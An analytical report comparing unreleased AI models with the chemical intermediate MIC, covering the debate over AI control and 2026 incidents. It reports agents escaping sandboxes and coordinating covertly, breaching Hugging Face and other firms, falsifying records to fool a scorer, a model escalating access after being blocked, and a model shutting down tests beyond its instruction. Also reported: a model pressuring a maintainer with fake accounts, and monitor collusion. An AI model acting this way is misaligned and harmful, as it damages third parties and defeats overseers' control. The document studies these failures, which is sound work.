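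They made a similar concession about misuse in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They point out that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They oppose far-reaching limits on what companies may release, partly because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They write that restricting access might help in the short run, but that governments should use the time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. They call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, important but insufficient.

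The essay discusses what companies should be allowed to release, not the models they keep. By its reasoning, though, there are still a few months when insiders have abilities that nobody else has. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those months too short to make restrictions on release worthwhile, but they could be long enough for a thief or a rogue employee to do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also studied automated AI research, the activity at the centre of Apollo's scenarios. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, describes their experiment. They and their colleagues found two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to write down their main research questions. For each question, they gave a frontier AI agent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had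 written.

The reviewers rejected both papers. Some of the directions the agents had proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying new approaches. Both stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model use.

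Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both limitations, as well as their own well-known position in the debate, and plan to repeat the test with newer models. They also accept that agents speed up work whose results a computer can check, such as making existing systems more efficient. Their doubt is whether this will accelerate research as a whole, and they appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents do a fraction p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

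overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If agents do half of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If they do 95% of it at that speed, the factor is about 17. Amdahl's law alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the overall speedup depends on how much of the work agents cannot do and whether that share keeps shrinking.

Narayanan (2026) has since made the thesis conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with recursive self-improvement as his example. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects for such self-improvement. They describe alignment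 as one part of a broad set of defences and want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become the central one.

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of the argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal research model was the main driver of the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) says the model was never intended for public release. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their most important essays up to August 2026, and none of the titles concerns internal models or the intrusion. Narayanan has continued to discuss the thesis since then, including in an October interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

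A defender of the thesis could say that OpenAI was already using the model, so this too was harm from deployment. That reply is an inference, and it stretches "deployment" to cover use that begins well before any release.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, also from April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have AI far more capable than humans. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

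The reply first argues that the essay looks at the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It acknowledges that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Some developers are not cautious either. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after what the reply describes as an untested update, and was soon back in use.

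In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures include much harmless use. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two sides are partly measuring different things: how many people have tried AI and how much they rely on it.

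The dispute over adoption by doctors and lawyers hardly matters for internal models. The AI Futures Project says adoption matters most among AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using their newest model at once. Of the four stages, such a company needs only invention and part of innovation before a model can do its research. This is the reply's best point, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on slow diffusion does not answer it. They have to rely on their other claims, that research itself has bottlenecks and that people can control the resulting systems.

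*AI 2027* also doubts that control is enough without alignment. It says control will be useful while AI is near the human level, and could even work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent, but it does not expect AI to stay that limited. It illustrates the problem with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everybody else. A good password will protect you only from the second group.

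Ordinary computer security assumes that you know who your friends are and that your enemies will spend only limited effort on you. Intelligence agencies can't assume either, so they secure their computers and also try to make sure that their employees aren't working for the other side. *AI 2027* argues that a very capable AI would be the kind of adversary these agencies face, and that using one AI to guard against another fails if both are misaligned, because they could collude.

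That objection is especially relevant inside an AI company, where agents may write the monitoring software or review each other's work. But it depends on AI becoming much more capable than people working with AI, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor reject as incoherent. If they are right, the company's security staff will be able to keep up by using AI themselves.

The reply also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, yet forecasters disagree widely about it too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The *AI 2027* authors argue that people who called a pandemic too speculative to worry about in early 2020 made the same mistake of treating uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. They have a point, but their argument doesn't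 give a probability for misalignment, and neither did METR.

### The joint article of November 2025

Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a list of what they agree on in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

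Both camps agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. If companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor would no longer call AI normal. Until then, both camps expect AI to do very well on tests and still fail at some simple jobs. None of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

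Several of the points apply to models before release. Both camps say that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They say current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres and technology companies. They also want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems regularly during training and at the end of it. Both camps say developers should have to be open about their safety measures, and employees who report problems should have better legal protection.

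Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with *AI 2027* that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. AI companies openly plan to automate their own research. *AI 2027* predicts that this will lead to explosive progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to hold it back. Both call for companies to promptly disclose their latest capabilities, the methods they use to control their models and any safety incidents.

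This concedes a lot to the view that internal models matter. If harm came only from release, nobody would need auditors during training, and secret progress in a laboratory would be only a commercial matter. The joint article is easiest to reconcile with the normal-technology thesis if "deployment" includes a company's own use of its models. METR's three channels then fit the thesis too, because a thief, an employee or a rogue agent can do harm only when the model is running. But the thesis then gives no reason to delay safety measures until release.

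### The remaining disagreement about internal models

The two camps still disagree about how capable a model can become without leaving the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will create strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models bigger, because AI would need long experience of the real world, which limits the pace. If they are right, keeping a model from customers also deprives it of much of the experience it would need to become extremely capable. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could produce such a model largely inside the company. In November 2025, its authors' median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

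Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with *AI 2027* about whether restricted access and monitoring would be enough to contain the most capable internal models. They expect these methods to remain useful as AI improves, with alignment as a helpful addition. *AI 2027* predicts that these methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so a company would have to solve alignment before building such a system, whether or not it meant to sell it.

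*AI 2027* would focus policy on the leading companies, because it expects their models to become dangerous long before openly available ones do. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They worry that rules meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power in the companies that already have it.

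## Which unreleased models resemble a chemical intermediate

An unreleased model may be a half-trained copy that nobody will load again, or a finished product that goes on sale next week. Only some of these models have much in common with MIC. The definition of an intermediate in European law provides a way to sort them. The definition has to be exact because the law treats intermediates differently from other chemicals.

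### Intermediates in European law

The European Union (2015) defines an intermediate in REACH, its main chemicals regulation, as a substance that a company makes and uses "in order to be transformed into another substance". REACH divides intermediates by where they go before they are transformed. A non-isolated intermediate stays inside the reaction equipment, except for samples. This equipment includes the pipes leading to the next reaction but not storage tanks. An on-site isolated intermediate leaves the equipment, usually for a tank, and is transformed on the same site. A transported isolated intermediate goes to another site before it is transformed.

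MIC fits all of these descriptions, depending on the plant. In 1985, DuPont developed a process that made MIC as a gas and fed it almost immediately into the reaction that produced the pesticide, according to the National Research Council. Its factory in LaPorte, Texas, had no MIC tank and held only a small amount of MIC at any moment, so the MIC there was close to a non-isolated intermediate. At Bhopal, MIC was stored in tank 610, which made it an on-site isolated intermediate.

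Union Carbide's plant at Institute also shipped MIC elsewhere. National Academies Press' *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience* reports that in the 1960s the plant made MIC only for other factories and companies, and used none itself until 1976. By 1978 it had customers in France, India, Brazil and the United States. The American buyers included DuPont and FMC, another pesticide manufacturer, until Union Carbide cut back these shipments after the disaster.

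MIC was "never sold" only in the sense that farmers and gardeners couldn't buy it. REACH counts supplying a substance to any third party, even free of charge, as placing it on the market. Shipping MIC also spread the danger to other sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Firms Linked to Methyl Isocyanate Fined*, from February 1985, reports that four American plants kept stocks of MIC, although only Institute made it. FMC's plant in Middleport, New York, had spilled 40 gallons in November 1984, a few weeks before the Bhopal leak. A nearby elementary school had to evacuate, and 11 students and teachers breathed irritating fumes.

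According to *How to assess whether a substance is used as an intermediate* (2014), a guide from ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, a substance is an intermediate only if the manufacturer uses it in order to turn it into another substance. If there is a different technical reason for using it, it doesn't qualify. Solvents and catalysts aren't intermediates, because they help to make the product without turning into it. Many internal AI models wouldn't qualify either, because companies use them as tools.

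### Checkpoints

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run resembles a chemical intermediate because the company makes it in order to keep training it, and further training turns its weights into those of the finished model. During the run, the current weights stay in the chips' memory, much as a non-isolated intermediate stays in the reactor, and saving a copy to disk is like moving the intermediate into a storage tank.

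Developers can build several models from one checkpoint, just as manufacturers made both carbaryl and aldicarb from MIC. Faults in the intermediate can also carry over to the finished product. The National Research Council notes that impurities in MIC could spoil the coating of aldicarb granules, which then clumped in the equipment that spread them. Similarly, an unwanted behavior that a model learns early may persist in the finished version unless the developer notices it and trains it out.

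The comparison works less well for the level of danger. MIC is far more toxic than carbaryl, whereas an early checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model because it has had less training. Late checkpoints are more worrying because they may have nearly all the product's abilities without all the training that makes it behave well.

A model in training is also less enclosed than a chemical in a reactor. In reinforcement learning it attempts tasks on real computers, so it can misbehave before any employee has used it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that researchers looked for such misbehaviour by sampling several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts at training tasks. An older model summarised the records and flagged anything surprising, and the researchers read some of them themselves.

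In about 0.05% of training episodes, or 500 in a million, the model tried to get around network restrictions, reach the internet and download data that would let it skip the work. It succeeded in about 0.01%, or 100 in a million. In about 0.2% of episodes, it gave itself more access to its computer after being blocked, for example by opening a command line from an interface meant only for pointing and clicking. Telling the model not to do such things didn't always work.

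In every case Anthropic observed, the model used its internet access only to complete the task, and Anthropic saw no sign of a consistent hidden goal. These cases are therefore weak evidence for the scheming that Apollo describes. But in a few episodes, an analysis of the model's internal workings showed it reasoning about how a grader would score its work, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one episode, it was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

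Checkpoints leave the training system when staff start using them. Anthropic had let staff use earlier models as soon as the results of tests during training looked good enough. It introduced a 24-hour review before the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview in February 2026. During the review, only a small group could use the model as an agent, while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. In one, the team gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.

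The review found no consistent misaligned goals, and Anthropic went ahead. The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only after staff had begun using the model. For example, a researcher asked an early version to stop one test that was no longer useful, and the model shut down all similar tests anyone in the company was running, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Anthropic says such behaviour is rare and tends to come up in long sessions, and a small group could not run enough of those in a day to find it.

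By then staff were using the checkpoint as a tool while it was still being turned into the finished model, so it was no longer just an intermediate. A factory that stored MIC, by contrast, used it only to make the final product.

### Helpful-only versions

A helpful-only model is a side branch of training. Anthropic made one from Mythos Preview, without any safeguards, and used it in tests for catastrophic risks. Because its purpose was to show what Mythos Preview could do, it would not qualify as an intermediate under ECHA's test.

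The closest equivalent in REACH is a sample, which a manufacturer may take from the reactor without changing the intermediate's status. But a sample of MIC is a few grams out of tonnes, so it is proportionally less dangerous, whereas a helpful-only model has all the full model's abilities without its tendency to refuse requests.

Companies also use such versions for ordinary research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that a company controls its own computers and knows who its users are, so it can accept more risk for better performance. It may also let an internal model start training runs or direct other AI systems. Employees can sometimes rewrite the model's instructions, so they could make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

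A helpful-only model therefore has little in common with MIC as part of a production process. It is still closer to MIC as a hazard than an early checkpoint is, because it is more dangerous than the product and never reaches customers.

### Research prototypes

Some models are built only to test an idea and are never meant for release, such as the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. A company mostly gains knowledge from such a prototype. The prototype counts as a checkpoint if the company trains it further into a product, and as a tool if the company uses it to write training data for another model.

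REACH has its own rules for substances that companies make for product and process research. It also recognises scientific research, which it limits to less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. A chemist with a few grams of MIC could be badly hurt but could not cause another Bhopal. The term "research prototype" implies no such limit for an AI model, which can be as large as any the company sells, and more capable.

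### Finished models awaiting release

A finished model that is about to go on sale resembles a sack of carbaryl in the warehouse more than a tank of MIC. GPT-5 was in this position in 2025, while outside testers were trying it. The developer may still add filters or correct a fault, but it will sell essentially the same model. Such a model can still do harm before release if someone steals it or staff misuse it, as METR argues.

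It isn't always clear at the time whether a company is delaying a model or withholding it for good. MIC doesn't become a consumer product with time, but a withheld model, or one like it, may. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it planned to use what it learned in releasing later models. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a different model of the same class, to the public. Ordinary subscribers could then use a kind of model that only selected partners had been allowed to use in April.

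The safeguards were the main change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train another model on its answers, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

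Anthropic's next pair after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also one model with different safeguards, according to its November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is the public version and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Aldicarb is a better chemical comparison for these pairs. Farm workers could handle it safely only as granules, which still contained the poison. Fable likewise still contains the abilities of Mythos, and a customer who got past the filters could use them. A sack of carbaryl, by contrast, would not contain the MIC used to make it.

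A company may never release some of its finished models, perhaps including those that employees in Mills's article consider too unsafe to release. These models would resemble MIC in that they never reach the public, but they would be intermediates only if the company turned them into something else.

### Models shared with selected partners

About 150 organisations received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By June they had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. Much like the trade in MIC, this arrangement gave a few industrial customers the hazardous product, while the public received only what came of its use, which was safer software rather than pesticides. Like a chemical supplier, Anthropic also set conditions, allowing partners to use the model only for cybersecurity and urging them not to use it where a reckless action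 could do damage that would be hard to reverse.

A model resembles a transported intermediate less closely when partners use it through an interface, because it stays with the developer. FMC had MIC in its own tank and could spill it. These partners don't receive the model's weights, so they can't lose them, and the developer can cut off their access. They can still misuse the model or let an agent run out of control. FMC's MIC also became part of its pesticides, whereas a model isn't used up when it repairs a partner's software and doesn't become part of that software.

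### Models that are both sold and used internally

The same chemical can be a product or an intermediate, depending on its use. At Institute, the company sold the pesticide methomyl to customers abroad and also used it to make another pesticide, thiodicarb.

Charnock and colleagues similarly define internally deployed models by the work they do. They include any model that does AI research, produces training data, tests other models or maintains the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper, like Apollo, count only systems that are available exclusively inside the company. Under this narrower definition, a model stops being internally deployed on the day of its release, even if it keeps doing the same work with the same access. The broader definition is more useful for judging danger. It also distinguishes being unreleased from being used internally, and much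 of the risk from agents comes from internal use.

### Differences between MIC and a model

Making carbaryl uses up the MIC, which is how the Bhopal plant got rid of its remaining stock. But training that continues from a checkpoint only reads the saved weights, so the file stays on the disk until the company deletes it. This makes theft only somewhat more worrying, because most old checkpoints are soon less capable than models on sale.

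The theft of a model's weights may be harder to notice than the theft of a drum of MIC, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original where it was. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The quantity on site matters a great deal for MIC but is a poor measure of the danger of a stored model. Ten copies are no more capable than one, though the company has to guard each of them, and half a file of weights is useless. However, a thief needs a lot of expensive hardware to run a large model, while escaped MIC can do harm without any equipment.

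MIC is also the same substance every day. The process at Institute produced it at 99.9% purity, so a toxicity test on one batch was a good guide to the next. Internal models can change continuously, as Kwon and Casper point out, because they have no customers who expect a stable version. The company may train them further or connect them to new systems at any time. A safety test from last month may therefore apply to a version no longer in use, which makes internal models harder to assess than MIC.

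The most important difference is that a model can act. Escaped MIC drifts with the wind, but a model that meets an obstacle may look for another way around, as Mythos Preview did in training when its network restrictions blocked it. A barrier that can contain a gas may therefore fail against a model that tries many different ways to get past it.

But developers can retrain a model that behaves dangerously, a remedy chemists don't have for MIC. Anthropic changed its training of Mythos Preview several times because of what it had seen, and all the most severe incidents involved earlier versions. A model inside a company is also limited in what it can do. An early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted test computer when a simulated user told it to, but it did not show that it could reach its own weights, which were on a separate system with tighter security.

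The last difference is that customers are often paying for the model's dangerous ability itself. A gardener has no use for the reactivity that makes MIC dangerous. DuPont and FMC did want it, but only to make pesticides, and DuPont could still sell the same products without stored MIC. Anthropic's partners wanted Mythos Preview for the same skill that led Anthropic to withhold it from everyone else. If a developer removed that skill before release, people defending their own systems would lose it too.

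This strengthens the worry in one respect, because an AI company has a commercial reason to make such abilities as strong as it can, whereas Union Carbide gained nothing from MIC being poisonous to people. But it weakens the idea that most of the danger must be inside the company. Almost all the danger from MIC came before the product reached customers, because the factory had used it up by then. A model's ability to break into computers remains after release, so customers can misuse it too.

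## Incidents and risk assessments involving unreleased models

The clearest case of an unreleased model harming outsiders is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over one weekend, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, entered Hugging Face's live servers and copied private data, all without instructions from a person.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used it for research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the case is harder to use as evidence about unreleased models.

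### A test of hacking skill

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. In each task, the agent must use a particular flaw in a program to capture a hidden piece of text, or flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet connection. However, they could download software packages from a shared store on OpenAI's network, and that store was connected to the internet.

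OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes other protections that its products had but these tests lacked, including the standing instructions that steer a model in ChatGPT and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of trouble, but this monitoring did not cover the ExploitGym tests.

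Some of the tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22% of the total, yet those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Comparing the rate for the 198 unsolved tasks with the rate for the other 700 gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that spent longer reasoning about a task were also more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI had trained the research model not to give up easily, and there was often no legitimate way to succeed at these tasks.

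### Warning signs from May

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online by breaking into the package store, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and began leaving their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the store.

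By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the store. Others, which had limited web access, were using login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public view. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store. A security alert went off the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test, noted that agents were using the store to pass messages, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders then found that agents had taken it over, so they rebuilt it and closed the flaw they knew about. The leaders of the response still did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet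 on 8 July.

Axios summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The May events also had a more lasting effect because they happened during training, when a successful attempt changes the model's weights. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set one. The agent took full control of its computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply.

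Anthropic had seen similar behaviour while training Mythos Preview. The consequences went further at OpenAI, because a model that had learned such behaviour in training used it against another company.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed online, and shared them on the rebuilt message board. The next day, agents used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level control in more than one of the company's computer clusters.

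By the end of 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They had taken complete control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent edited a private repository and proposed adding its change to the company's code, but nobody accepted it. Agents also copied private test data, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent put some of it in a public dataset.

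The intrusion also affected other companies. Agents took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing firm, and used it as a base. OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services. They used two of the accounts for storage or relaying traffic, and only read data in the other two.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, published its account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion itself earlier that week. It found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and informed the police.

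Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. It thought someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. It did not mention the possibility that the agents came from another company's test of an unreleased prototype. Hospitals in Bhopal similarly had to treat people without knowing which gas they had breathed.

When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The agents had run without such filters. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders need access to capable AI.

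### Detection and response at OpenAI

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity around OpenAI's package store. By then, agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a second internal-only model, from the same family as the company's forthcoming Astra but with different post-training. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

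On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. OpenAI's alert had come eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and concerned a different attack. Hugging Face might have traced the intruders anyway, since it had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

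OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and cut the research environment's internet access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. It then found another, little-used checkpoint from the family and shut that down on 29 July, which shows that it did not have a complete inventory of its models when it reported that all work had stopped.

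OpenAI encrypted the main model's weights and put the affected checkpoints in restricted storage. By METR's reasoning about possession, these steps greatly reduced the danger of theft but did not eliminate it.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, is that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses in which a model had access to tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised the possibility that European rules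 did not cover the prototype.

### METR and Redwood's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

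Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That does not mean the unreleased model was 19 times as dangerous, because the report doesn't give the number of agents that each model had in the tests. A fairer comparison starts with agents that had found the board. The investigators had 1,074 transcripts of such agents from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers came from the first group and 5% from the second, the shares that joined were roughly

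research model: 665 / 1,074 ≈ 62%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 35 / 122 ≈ 29%.

By these rough figures, the unreleased model was about twice as likely to join in. The public model, with the same kind of reduced safeguards, also joined in often enough to show that the danger did not come only from an unusual prototype.

OpenAI at first said that the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to also check their records to see whether they had captured the flag in the intended way. They were looking for data at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the records, so the attack could not have improved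 their scores.

The agents' cooperation was more organised than OpenAI had intended. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Others agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. By 11 July the attack had become the board's main activity, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active there at that stage quickly joined it.

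Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One stopped for that reason, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. A few refused outright. After seeing what others were doing to Hugging Face, one wrote: "clearly unethical. We won't." Some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. That is serious misconduct, but it falls short of the scheming in Apollo's scenarios because these agents were only trying to get a passing score.

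The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, although the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model. Because there was far too much material for three people to read, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Those agents made mistakes, and the researchers could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. The agreed questions also did not cover whether the attacking agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

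### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own tests. The incidents that came to light involved unreleased, restricted and public models, but only the unreleased and restricted ones can be compared with MIC.

| Who ran or disclosed the test | Model | Status of the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal-only research model | Unreleased | Did most of the Hugging Face intrusion |
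| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Took a smaller part in it |
| Anthropic | Internal research prototype, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Unreleased, restricted and public, respectively | Entered the systems of three organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
| Meta | A Meta model | Unclear | Entered an outside company's systems |
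| Google | A Gemini model | Unclear | Entered three companies' systems |

Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment, so it was connected to the real internet and the models did not have to break out. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real.

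The first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed a fourth case that Anthropic revealed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. Four cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 35,000, but a rate per run is a poor guide to how rare such incidents are when agents can influence one another. Most of OpenAI's 700 attackers joined after finding the same message board, so their attacks were not independent.

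In a later assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, but the model went well beyond what the test allowed. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed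 the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. This is better evidence of recklessness than Anthropic's cases, where a model could have believed everything was simulated.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* cites Meta's incident, among others, as evidence of a problem across the industry. The Indian Express reported Google's incident in September. The two cases are relevant to the comparison with MIC only if the models involved were unreleased or restricted. Otherwise, they are evidence about the dangers of testing in general.

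OpenAI's own list of incidents also grew. SecurityWeek reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems took over an outside website in May and changed the style of their posts when a moderator tried to delete them. Nobody monitoring the agents noticed for three months. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of this activity was what OpenAI calls "agent spam", material that agents post on other people's websites and the owners then have to clean up. OpenAI also had to remove users' images from hosting sites. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* states that the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe case OpenAI had found.

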